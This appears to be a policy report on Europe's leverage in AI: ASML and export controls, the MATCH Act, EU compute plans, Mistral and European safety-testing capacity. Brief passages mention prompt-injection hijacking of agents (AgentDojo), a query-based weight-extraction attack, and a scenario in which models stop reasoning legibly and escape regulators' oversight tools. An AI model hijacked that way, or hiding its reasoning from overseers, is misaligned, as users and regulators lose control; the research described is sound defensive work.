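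The American export controls suggest that the Dutch had some influence. The United States restricted its own companies first, at a cost to equipment makers such as Lam Research. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said that allies had asked for the United States to have "skin in the game", and called the controls a "down payment". The controls also addressed a long-standing Dutch complaint that American equipment was helping Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV machines.

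ASML also continued to sell to China for months after the deal. New Dutch licences in September 2023 allowed shipments until January 2024, and ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

However, the former officials explained both developments differently. The United States would have restricted its own companies only if it expected this to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the Dutch did not win the delay before their controls as a later concession. The large shipments in late 2023 seem to have resulted from a misunderstanding or a Dutch failure to keep to the deal, and the Netherlands revoked licences soon after the Americans found out. The Dutch government itself was surprised by how much ASML had sold.

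The Americans could have used the Foreign Direct Product Rule from the start. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". The main reason former officials gave Dylan for the delay was that President Biden wanted to work with allies rather than coerce them. Some also feared that companies would design American parts out of their products. None of the former American officials cited the risk of Dutch retaliation.

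The evidence against Dutch leverage is stronger, but the study has limits. Dylan published it as a preview of a forthcoming paper, and it covers a single negotiation. Former officials may exaggerate how much control they had, and people who believe in alliances may not describe an ally's cooperation as leverage even when they needed that cooperation. The interviews show that American officials did not expect the Netherlands to threaten to withhold machines, but they cannot show how the officials would have responded, because the Netherlands never made such a threat.

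The study may even overstate the influence the Dutch would have today. If the Biden administration held back mainly because it valued its allies, an administration that values them less has less reason to do so.

### Could ASML give Europe leverage over the United States?

The three conditions for leverage in the wind-turbine example come from Dylan's study.

ASML is hard to replace. The United States has no other supplier of EUV machines, and neither do TSMC and Samsung, which make chips for American companies. Machines already in factories would keep working for a time, but they need spare parts and ASML's engineers.

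It is less clear which side would lose more. If the Netherlands stopped all deliveries of EUV machines, American technology companies would probably lose more money than ASML. But ASML's annual revenue is equivalent to roughly 3 per cent of Dutch GDP, and no American company is that large compared with the American economy. The Netherlands would also feel the loss sooner, because ASML would lose income immediately while chipmakers could keep using the machines they have. The United States could therefore expect the Dutch to give in first, even if a long dispute would cost the United States more in total.

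The Netherlands probably could not withstand retaliation. The United States could stop supplying light sources to ASML, restrict the company's use of American software or impose tariffs, and the Netherlands depends on the United States for military protection. A former official told Dylan that in a cycle of retaliation it was "hard to see the Dutch winning out". Stopping the light sources would hurt the United States too, because ASML could not build new machines without them. But the United States has many other ways to respond, and the Netherlands would badly hurt itself by using its one very powerful asset.

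The Dutch have more room for small acts of non-cooperation, such as sharing less information about Chinese buyers or taking longer to adopt controls. The United States could still impose its own rules, but they would be harder to enforce without help from Dutch customs and ASML. The Netherlands therefore has reason to expect consultation and perhaps a better timetable. This bargaining power is unlikely to make the United States accept European safety rules for AI or guarantee Europe access to American models.

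### Could it give Europe leverage over China?

China has no good substitute for ASML's EUV machines or its best DUV immersion machines. But the Netherlands already withholds EUV machines from China, so it cannot threaten to stop those sales. It could offer to allow them, but the United States would almost certainly use its own rules to prevent that. That leaves DUV machines and their maintenance as leverage. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), published by the Vandenberg Coalition, which supports tighter controls, says that China has imported hundreds of Dutch DUV immersion machines and that they need constant servicing.

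Cutting off China's supply of these machines would probably hurt China more than the Netherlands, at least at first. Chinese chipmakers would struggle to expand, and existing production could decline as machines broke down. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*), down from 33 per cent in 2025 (Techzine, *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*). The falling share makes it easier for ASML to survive a break with China, but each new restriction also gives Chinese factories more reason to buy local equipment.

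Chinese retaliation is again the hardest problem for Europe. In July 2023, days after the Dutch announced their DUV controls, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. China also refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and within two months this had forced some European car-parts makers to stop production lines.

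A dispute over Nexperia affected the Netherlands more directly. Nexperia, which belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips in Europe for cars and household appliances. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions because it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. Four days later China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finish and package about 70 per cent of its chips. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. China began allowing exports again after Presidents Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

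In that dispute, China got faster results from chips worth a few cents each than the Netherlands has got from ASML's far more complex lithography machines. A car factory stops within weeks if it runs out of a basic component, but a chip factory that cannot buy another lithography machine can keep using the ones it has. Europe could reduce this weakness by stockpiling components and finding other suppliers of rare earths, but new mines and refineries take years to build.

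### The MATCH Act

The United States may soon decide much of the remaining policy on DUV exports itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, is a bill that members of both parties introduced on 2 April. The original version would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials list the equipment that China cannot make in large numbers at a comparable quality. The list must include all DUV immersion machines, however precise they are.
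2. The United States asks allies that make such equipment to stop exporting it to China and to stop servicing machines in the Chinese factories that the bill covers.
3. After 150 days, officials either certify that all these allies have done so or name those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies are taking concrete steps.
4. If the certification fails, the United States applies its own controls to equipment from the allies it has named, even if the equipment contains only a trace of controlled American content.

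The bill exempts Chinese factories that foreign companies already own and operate, and it would expire after five years. It also lets the United States lift its controls on an ally's equipment once that ally adopts equivalent controls. The Dutch government could therefore keep its own licensing system, but only if it made the decisions the United States wanted.

Supporters of the bill argue that current rules let ASML sell equipment in China when American companies cannot sell theirs. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, objects that the bill would make Chinese companies develop competing machines faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, and China was already trying to replace ASML's machines. But his argument is plausible, because a ban would leave Chinese suppliers with customers who could no longer buy from ASML. The ban would probably slow Chinese chipmaking for some years and later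 make it less dependent on Europe.

Estimates of ASML's losses vary. *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (Pascoe, 2026) reports that earnings per share could also fall by about 12 per cent. In the worst case, ASML could lose half its revenue from servicing existing DUV immersion machines. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the lost sales at up to $9 billion, which seems to assume that ASML would lose most of its Chinese business.

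Dutch ministers have lobbied against the bill in Washington since at least June, when they made their second visit in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

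The European Commission supports the Dutch government in its dispute with the United States over ASML's business in China. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should agree on export controls rather than impose them on each other, according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026). Neither the Commission nor the Dutch government has publicly threatened to withhold machines from American customers.

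Congress has weakened the bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes earlier changes to objections from allies and American technology companies. The version with those changes still restricted DUV immersion machines throughout China. Lawmakers also dropped a blanket ban on certain etching tools (Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*). The changes show that lobbying can have an effect, but not how much European lobbying contributed, because American companies that sell to China also wanted a weaker bill.

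On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act might miss this year's defence bill because it was too broad. Later that day a senior House Republican published the text of the defence bill, which included a softened MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the softened version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The new text keeps the exemption for foreign companies' existing factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK, according to Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026).

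As of 9 December the House had not yet voted, though it could that week, and Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for two days of talks. The Senate and the president would also have to approve the bill. If it became law at the end of December with the original deadlines, allies would have until about the end of May 2027 to comply, or late August with the extension.

### Could control over lithography make AI safer?

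Current controls aim to slow China's military and technological progress. A government worried about catastrophic risk might instead want to use lithography to check how much compute countries are building or to slow the build-up everywhere.

Lithography machines are easier to count than chips. Dylan estimates that ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, each enormous and dependent on the company for support. In July 2026 the US Commerce Secretary told ASML that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied it and said it could account for every installed machine through remote monitoring. If governments could check the monitoring data independently, they could use it to estimate how many advanced chips the world can make.

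The estimate would only be an upper limit, since the same machine can print chips for phones or for AI. Inspectors would also need production records from companies such as TSMC and a way to track the finished chips to data centres. China's DUV machines would be harder to monitor, and banning servicing could make this worse by removing ASML's engineers from the factories.

Slowing the build-up by restricting new machines would take a long time. Suppose an EUV machine processes 150 wafers an hour and runs 80 per cent of the time, and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures:

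150 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ÷ 20 ≈ 53,000 wafers a year

If each wafer yields 50 large AI processors, one EUV machine could support about 2.6 million processors a year. AI systems also need memory chips, some of which require EUV, so the total need for EUV machines would be higher. But chipmakers already have several hundred of these machines and could use more of them for AI. Halting deliveries might therefore limit growth after a few years but would do little in an emergency. Limits on finished chips or large data centres would work faster.

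The Dutch government could refuse export licences for new machines on its own, if it could justify this on security grounds under EU export law. To sustain this policy, it would need American support, because the machines use American light sources and the United States could retaliate. It would also need the support of Taiwan and South Korea, whose chipmakers would lose access to the machines, and of Germany, where Zeiss and Trumpf make essential parts. Unless China accepted limits on its own chipmaking, it could continue to expand with older machines and Chinese ones.

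If the United States and China agreed to limit compute, the Netherlands could help enforce the agreement by controlling deliveries of ASML's machines and sharing data on those installed. It is much less likely that the Netherlands could use ASML to force the two countries into such an agreement.

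## Could Europe build its own computing capacity and frontier models?

Europe would depend less on American models if it developed its own or hosted more of the data centres that run them. So far it has some public supercomputers and one serious developer of large general-purpose models, Mistral. Europe plans to build much more, but governments have committed little of the money needed.

### What governments have built, funded and planned

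EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating states, runs Europe's shared supercomputers. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A French machine, Alice Recoque, will follow in 2027. EuroHPC is also setting up 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers computing time and technical help. A EuroHPC JU presentation puts the investment in them at €2.6 billion.

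An "AI gigafactory" would be a much larger data centre for training and running advanced models, but none exists yet. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC invited companies to bid to build up to seven. Four must have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven are built, they will have at least 600,000 chips in total. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the sites would together more than double the EU's AI compute, but would use American chips.

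The advertised budget is €30 billion, of which €20 billion would come from private investors. The only firm EU commitment is about €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that governments will promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for construction. The EU can promise at most 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. If the equipment cost €4 billion, the EU would promise up to €680 million and member states at least as much. The companies would have to finance the whole site first and find customers for the remaining capacity. Another €4 billion of EU money depends on the budget after 2027, which member states have not agreed.

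EuroHPC has postponed the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that no bids had arrived, though companies often bid at the last moment. EuroHPC then moved the deadline for one of the two lots to February 2027 because member states needed more time to commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At least one group plans to bid: Nokia, Telia and three smaller firms want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as Stan reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). EuroHPC hoped to choose the winners in early 2027 and have their sites running within 18 months, so the first could open in 2028.

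The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, an initiative that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI. That sum is a target for combined public and private investment, not a Commission budget.

In early June 2026 the Commission proposed a technological sovereignty package. It includes the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission expects this to cost €200 billion by 2036, with private companies paying most of it, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The act would speed up permits and set four levels of sovereignty for public-sector cloud and AI services, with stricter requirements for more sensitive work. The package also includes Chips Act 2.0, a revision of the 2023 law through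 which the EU hoped to reach 20 per cent of world chip production by 2030. EU auditors concluded in 2025 that the EU would very probably miss that goal. The Commission also plans two Frontier AI Initiatives to support advanced European models.

American companies are spending far more. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to about $740 billion, some of it for purposes other than AI. At $1.15 to the euro, the gigafactory budget equals about 17 days of this spending.

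### How much money and compute does Mistral have?

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral, calls this the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. The four American companies spend that much in less than two days. Samsung led the round with the American investor PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) also lists BlackRock and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the investors, so some of Mistral's owners are not European.

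ASML bought about 11 per cent of Mistral for €1.3 billion in September 2025 (Evertiq, *ASML invests €1.3B in Mistral AI, forms strategic partnership*, 2025). The deal gave Mistral money and an important customer, since ASML (2025) wants to use AI models in its machines and research. It did not give Mistral a supply of chips, because ASML does not control who gets the processors made with its machines.

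Mistral used to rent its computing capacity from Microsoft, Google and the American firm CoreWeave. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for its own data centre south of Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power, according to Vucense (2026). Suppose each chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, and a training run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

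13,800 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

This is about eleven times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A gigafactory with 100,000 such chips could perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in the same time. Europe could therefore carry out a very large training run if it gave one developer a whole site for three months. But a developer also needs compute for experiments before the run and for serving customers afterwards, and a gigafactory has to sell time to many users.

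### Electricity, permits and capital

A large AI cluster needs hundreds of megawatts at a single site, according to *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the European technology think tank interface. Draghi's 2024 report found that EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones.

Europe's higher electricity price adds much less to the cost of a data centre than construction and equipment do. Suppose electricity costs $60 more per megawatt-hour in Europe than in Texas. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $530 million more. Based on the amount Mistral borrowed per megawatt, the same data centre would cost at least $19 billion to build and equip. If most of that goes on chips that lose their value within five years, the yearly cost is almost $4 billion. A developer short of compute might well pay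 the higher electricity bill if the data centre could open a year earlier.

New data centres in Europe often cannot open quickly. Ember's *Grids for data centres* warns that congested grids could slow the planned tripling of data centre capacity. The Centre for Future Generations' submission *AI data centres in Europe* proposes "Special Compute Zones" to speed up construction. However, faster permits can leave residents and environmental authorities less time to object.

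Investors also need to know who will pay for the computing time. The think tank interface found that only leading AI developers generate workloads large enough to fill a gigafactory, and that Mistral is the only such developer in Europe. It recommends combining the demand of many smaller users. The gigafactory tender instead lets "hyperscalers", the giant American cloud companies, act as main customers at first. Some of the new capacity could then go to the companies Europe wants to be independent of. Kyosovska and Renda (2025), in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, ask whether the sites could end up as "cathedrals in the desert".

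### The Europe 2031 scenario

*Europe 2031* is a roughly 18,000-word story about what could happen if Europe changes little. It appeared on 11 June 2026 and soon became a common topic among people working on AI policy in Brussels. The writer Tom Chivers produced it with seven AI researchers, investors and think-tank staff: Michiel Bakker, Judith Dada, Philip Fox, Daan Juijn, Alex Petropoulos, Lily Stelling and Stan van Baarsen. They worked mostly in their free time. The Arq Foundation, where Juijn and Petropoulos work, paid for the website and translation, and *Europe 2031* (2026) states that no money came from the AI industry. Juijn also co-wrote *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, so the two works are not independent.

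The story follows a Commission official who cannot get her superiors to take AI seriously and a European who founds a successful start-up in Silicon Valley. After an account of real events since January 2025, it continues as follows:

- **2027:** Criminals use a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos to launch a wave of ransomware. Organisations that had switched to weaker European AI suffer most. The United States and China then ban open frontier models.
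- **2028:** AI models stop reasoning in language that people can read, which breaks the tools regulators use to oversee them. The United States makes the Netherlands stop ASML's exports of older machines to China, and Europe gets nothing in return.
- **2029:** Compute runs short. The United States rations frontier AI by country and halves most of Europe's supply. The EU tries to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument but cannot find a qualified majority.
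- **2030:** The leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories. Unemployment and French debt rise, and the EU begins to break apart.
- **2031:** The United States demands control of ASML. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or stand alone and decline.

Under one proposal, Europe would invest in compute, energy and chips on a scale it has not attempted in peacetime, partly with American companies. It would also build up robotics and industrial AI, screen foreign takeovers of manufacturers, and adopt Danish-style labour rules that make dismissals easier but pay for retraining. The proposal also includes a coalition of middle powers and a positive vision of AI to win over voters.

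The story is not meant as a prediction. One part of it came true early, when the American government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models within two days of publication. But the real order lasted less than three weeks and came from a security concern, while in the story scarcity leads to years of rationing.

Frederike, a technology-policy writer, published the most detailed critique. She shares the authors' frustration with Europe's slow response, but objects that they ignore the consequences of spending heavily on assumptions that turn out to be false, while describing those of doing too little. The recommendations would pay off only if AI spreads through the economy within years, the best models stay well ahead, and European users keep enough of the gains after paying American suppliers. She points out that the gap between open and closed models has shrunk from one or two years to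 a few months. If it stays small, Europe would be paying high prices for access to technology that is getting much cheaper.

Her objection is strong against a plan that succeeds only if every assumption holds, but weaker against investments that would be useful anyway. A power line to an industrial site keeps its value even if demand for AI is lower than expected, unlike a warehouse of five-year-old chips. Europe could prepare sites and grid connections now and commit to buying most of the chips later.

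### Where do the 55 gigawatts come from?

In the more hopeful future at the end of the story, Europe has 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2031, up from about 5 per cent now. Europe 2031 measures compute by the power it needs and expects a world total of about 370 gigawatts by then:

0.15 × 370 gigawatts ≈ 55 gigawatts

55 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 480 terawatt-hours a year

Frederike notes that this is more electricity than Germany used in 2024. It is also more than a sixth of what the EU generates.

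The most uncertain figure is 370 gigawatts, more than twelve times the roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The forecast revises an earlier one of 435 gigawatts by 2030 downwards to account for expected shortages, mainly of EUV machines, which would slow growth from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. As a check, it also estimates that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031 and that half their capacity could supply 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI chips. This shows that 370 gigawatts is physically possible, but not that anyone will want to pay for the chips. If the world built only half as much, a 15 per cent share would need 28 gigawatts and about 240 terawatt-hours a year.

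The 15 per cent share is a political goal, chosen as a step towards matching Europe's share of world GDP, which is roughly 25 per cent. The calculation assumes that every data centre runs at full power all year. At 80 per cent of full power, consumption would be about 385 terawatt-hours.

The paper projects that Europe will reach almost 21 gigawatts by 2031 without a change of policy, if companies build most of what they have announced. The new policy would therefore account for 34 of the 55 gigawatts, or about 300 terawatt-hours a year. Frederike compares the 55 gigawatts with the 2 gigawatts Europe has today, which makes the increase much larger.

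The gigafactories would supply only a small part of this. Mistral's data centre needs about 3.2 kilowatts per chip, so 600,000 similar chips in the gigafactories would need 1.9 gigawatts, less than 4 per cent of the increase from 2 to 55 gigawatts. At the cost per gigawatt implied by Mistral's loan, the full increase would cost at least $1 trillion. European governments could not pay for that from their present budgets, which is why the proposal relies on American companies to build much of it.

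### Hosting American data centres

RAND Europe (2025) advised the Commission to aim for "strategic indispensability" instead of trying to own every part of the AI supply chain. Europe would build infrastructure that AI companies need and use it to negotiate access to compute and frontier models. *Europe 2031* proposes that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft build in Europe in exchange for guaranteed access. In *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026), Juijn said that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American data centres, but only if they were in Europe.

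He also connects hosting with the AI Act, which works because American developers want European customers. If compute became so scarce that they could sell all of it at home, they would have less reason to accept European rules. Data centres in Europe would give them something else to lose.

In a shortage, developers could not quickly replace 15 per cent of the world's compute. But European hospitals and companies would rely on the same data centres and lose service as soon as the power went off. The developer could also delete its models remotely, and the American government could stop deliveries of new chips. Europe would then lose the access it had bargained for, though it would keep the buildings and processors, which could run open models.

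A contract would not solve this, because American companies have to obey American law, as Anthropic did in June. Frederike adds that in the story the United States halves Europe's supply as a routine response to scarcity, and asks why a promise of access would survive a shortage. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that the plan would create "a false sense of security". Hosting could still help Europe negotiate over prices or priority for public services, where neither side would want to risk a complete break.

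### Building a European frontier developer

No American official can withdraw a model that a European company owns and runs in Europe. European regulators could also easily oversee its developer, and Europe would gain engineers who know how to train frontier models. Mistral has already produced the strongest model from outside the United States and China, with a small fraction of its competitors' funding.

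Reaching the frontier would be difficult. Juijn told Science|Business that Europe should assume it has lost the competition in large language models. He would still support research on alternatives such as "world models", which learn how physical environments behave and which the French researcher Yann LeCun has championed. Frederike also doubts that Europe can beat the leading developers, but thinks it could gain skills and control at a much lower cost by training smaller models or adapting open ones.

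A European developer would remain vulnerable to American policy as long as it trained on Nvidia chips. According to european.cloud (2026), the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure chips for the gigafactories. But all three companies are American, and a letter of intent cannot override an export control. A developer with enough chips already installed could keep working through a short cut-off, so Mistral is more useful to Europe as a backup than as a competitor to OpenAI.

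### A "CERN for AI"

CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European states share machines that none of them would build alone. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want to pool public money, compute and researchers in the same way. The Centre for Future Generations estimated in 2025 that a full version would cost about €30–35 billion over its first three years. In November 2025 the Commission began a much smaller pilot called RAISE, with about €107 million for AI in science.

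A public laboratory could study how to control AI systems without having to release a product every few months. It could also include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway, which all belong to CERN but not to the EU. *Compute for Good*, a 2024 report, recommends using the AI factories to test what such an institution could look like. It also suggests giving the AI Office a compute fund for evaluating frontier systems.

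The comparison with CERN has limits. A particle accelerator can be useful for decades, while AI chips need replacing after a few years. Physicists who want to build a collider have few private employers to choose from, but AI researchers can earn far more in California. CERN publishes its results, whereas a laboratory that trained a dangerous model would have to keep the weights secret, perhaps even from some of the governments that paid for it. These problems are much smaller for a laboratory that tests models and does safety research than for one that tries to build the world's best model.

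### Using other developers' models

Europe could also leave building the most expensive models to others and use them to make better drugs, machines and robots. Meyers recommends concentrating on lithography, chip packaging and specialised models. European manufacturers could build on their own industrial data, and many of their tasks do not need the newest model.

This strategy is the cheapest, and it works best if models become interchangeable and their prices fall. But losing in language models would not by itself give Europe an advantage in robotics. Frederike notes that Amazon already has more than a million industrial robots and gives robotics start-ups cloud credits. A European robot maker could end up running its products on a competitor's servers.

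### Would a European developer make the race more dangerous?

Companies racing to build more capable AI each have a reason to shorten their safety tests before a rival releases something better. Another developer adds to that pressure, and someone could steal a dangerous model from it. Mistral also often publishes its models' weights. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risk, told Schaefer that Europe should not copy the American approach "because of the safety consequences".

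Europe 2031 accepts that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, but argues that Europe cannot reduce that risk unless it has enough power to make others listen. It also argues that a stronger Europe would be a more responsible counterweight to the United States and China.

Both arguments depend on how close to the frontier Europe gets. A European developer six months behind would put little pressure on OpenAI and give Europe little say over what OpenAI does, and catching up would increase both. The reply also assumes that Europe would use its influence for safety, which is uncertain. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, partly to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Governments that own part of a frontier developer may become less willing to regulate it. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended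 inquiry* warns of a related danger, that American companies and officials will exploit Europe's technological weakness to push for deregulation.

Hosting data centres adds less to the AI race. Europe 2031 argues that chip factories are already working near their limit, so a data centre in Portugal would mostly use chips that would otherwise go elsewhere. If electricity rather than chips became the main shortage, European sites would increase the world's total compute and could speed up development.

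### Which strategy would change how frontier AI is developed?

Industrial applications of AI could earn Europe a great deal, but they would not change how OpenAI and Anthropic train and test their models. A European frontier developer could show that stricter testing is compatible with commercial success, but Europe is unlikely to have one at present levels of investment.

The effect of hosting data centres depends on what they are used for. The AI Office's inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, so a large training site there would bring part of a developer's work within their reach. A government could also make a grid connection conditional on strong protection for model weights or on access for outside testers. But Europe 2031 proposes a build-out mainly for running finished models, according to Frederike, and by the time a model is finished, its developer has already made many of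 the decisions that matter for safety. Developers would also favour whichever country asked for least, so European governments would have to agree on common conditions.

Public compute for testing is a smaller step and probably the best value for influencing safety. The AI Office can already demand access to a model, but it needs machines and experts to test one thoroughly. With a reserved share of a gigafactory's compute, it could repeat a developer's dangerous-capability tests or run ones the developer had left out. The developer would then have to respond to independent evidence about its model, even if Europe had no competing model.

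## What influence do European researchers and public testing bodies have?

Compute for testing is useful only to people who know how to test frontier models. European universities train many such people, though a large share of the best go to work in the United States. Even so, researchers in Europe have found flaws that American developers then fixed. The British government also runs a testing body, and leading developers often give it access to their models before release. No law requires developers to give it this access, and the White House interrupted the access in September 2026.

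### How many top AI researchers work in Europe?

According to Negele and colleagues, about 8 per cent of top AI researchers worked in continental Europe in 2022, another 8 per cent in the United Kingdom, 12 per cent in China and a majority in the United States. The figures come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which identifies top researchers by their papers at NeurIPS, a highly selective machine-learning conference. The tracker's most exclusive group, roughly the top 2 per cent, is people whose papers the organisers chose for oral presentation.

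Negele and colleagues also write that China hosts around 47 per cent of top-tier researchers. MacroPolo's figure is for researchers who took their first degree in China, many of whom work elsewhere. Conference papers are also an imperfect measure of frontier skill, because companies that keep their best methods secret publish less.

The EU is short of advanced AI engineers. Negele and colleagues cite an estimate of fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy, while people who can apply basic AI methods outnumber the jobs for them. Several EU countries have more AI experts per head than the United States, but these experts are spread over many small centres. Amsterdam, Berlin and Paris are the only EU cities among the world's 25 largest AI hubs. London, outside the EU, ranks eighth.

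Newer studies cover the wider AI workforce. *Talent in, talent out*, by interface, tracks more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals and finds the EU's highest concentrations of AI researchers and engineers in Germany and the Netherlands. It also finds that, among American workers who changed jobs, the share who took one abroad rose from just under 3 per cent in 2021 to nearly 6 per cent in 2025. Some of them will have gone to India or Singapore rather than Europe, and these two figures do not show how much of the rise came after President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

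Desmarais (2026), in *Which European countries are attracting the world's top AI talent?*, describes Europe as a "third market" for AI workers, helped by American visa restrictions. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found research talent declining in English-speaking hubs and stable in continental Europe. In a much-quoted 2025 *Nature* poll, 75 per cent of responding American scientists were considering a move abroad. This is weaker evidence, because scientists who wanted to leave had more reason to answer, most respondents were not AI researchers, and those considering a move may not make one. In January 2026 Kiorri, in *The AI brain drain*, still described many of Europe's best researchers, engineers and founders as leaving, mostly for the United States, Britain and the Gulf.

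Continental Europe is therefore probably gaining AI workers, but none of these studies shows that it is gaining many of the few thousand people who can build or thoroughly test a frontier model.

### What can universities do with their compute?

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, connects machine-learning groups at around 40 sites and runs a doctoral programme in which students work in more than one country. It somewhat reduces the disadvantage of having research centres scattered across Europe, but it does not give them a large shared computer.

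The most ambitious academic model in Europe is Swiss. In September 2025 the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, together with its weights, code and a full account of its training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

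This is less than two-thirds of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and about a seventeenth of what Mistral's data centre near Paris could do in 90 days. Apertus also had unusually good access to Alps, a public supercomputer with about 10,000 Nvidia chips. Most academics apply for much smaller amounts of time on national or EuroHPC machines. That is enough to examine the inner workings of an open model or test attacks on a commercial one, but not to study how dangerous abilities emerge in the largest training runs, which only the developers can observe.

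### Has academic research changed what developers do?

Developers sometimes adopt tests that European academics designed. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich published AgentDojo, which measures whether instructions hidden in an email or web page can hijack an AI agent. The American government's testing body used it on one of Anthropic's Claude models in January 2025, and Google DeepMind used it to evaluate a defence it had developed. A shared test makes results from different developers easier to compare.

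Outside findings can have a more direct effect. In March 2024 a team from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other institutions showed that a paying customer could extract part of a commercial model's weights by sending it ordinary queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Google employees led the work, so ETH Zurich deserves only part of the credit.

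Any effect from the people Europe trains is harder to find. Graduates of European universities work at all the leading American developers, but Europe has no say over what they do there, and nobody appears to have documented a safety decision that resulted from where the staff had studied.

There is also no documented case of a frontier developer changing course because of a European public model such as Apertus. Such models matter more as research material, because outsiders can check how the training data affected the model. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute tested in October 2026 whether removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models prevents misuse. The institute reported that the method worked but that retraining by someone else might later undo it. That result is useful to any company that publishes its weights, including Mistral.

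### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. A webinar announcement for the report by Negele and colleagues compares £100 million for AISI with €46 million for the EU's AI Office. The £100 million does not match AISI's yearly budget and may be the sum the government set aside in 2023, so the real gap is probably smaller.

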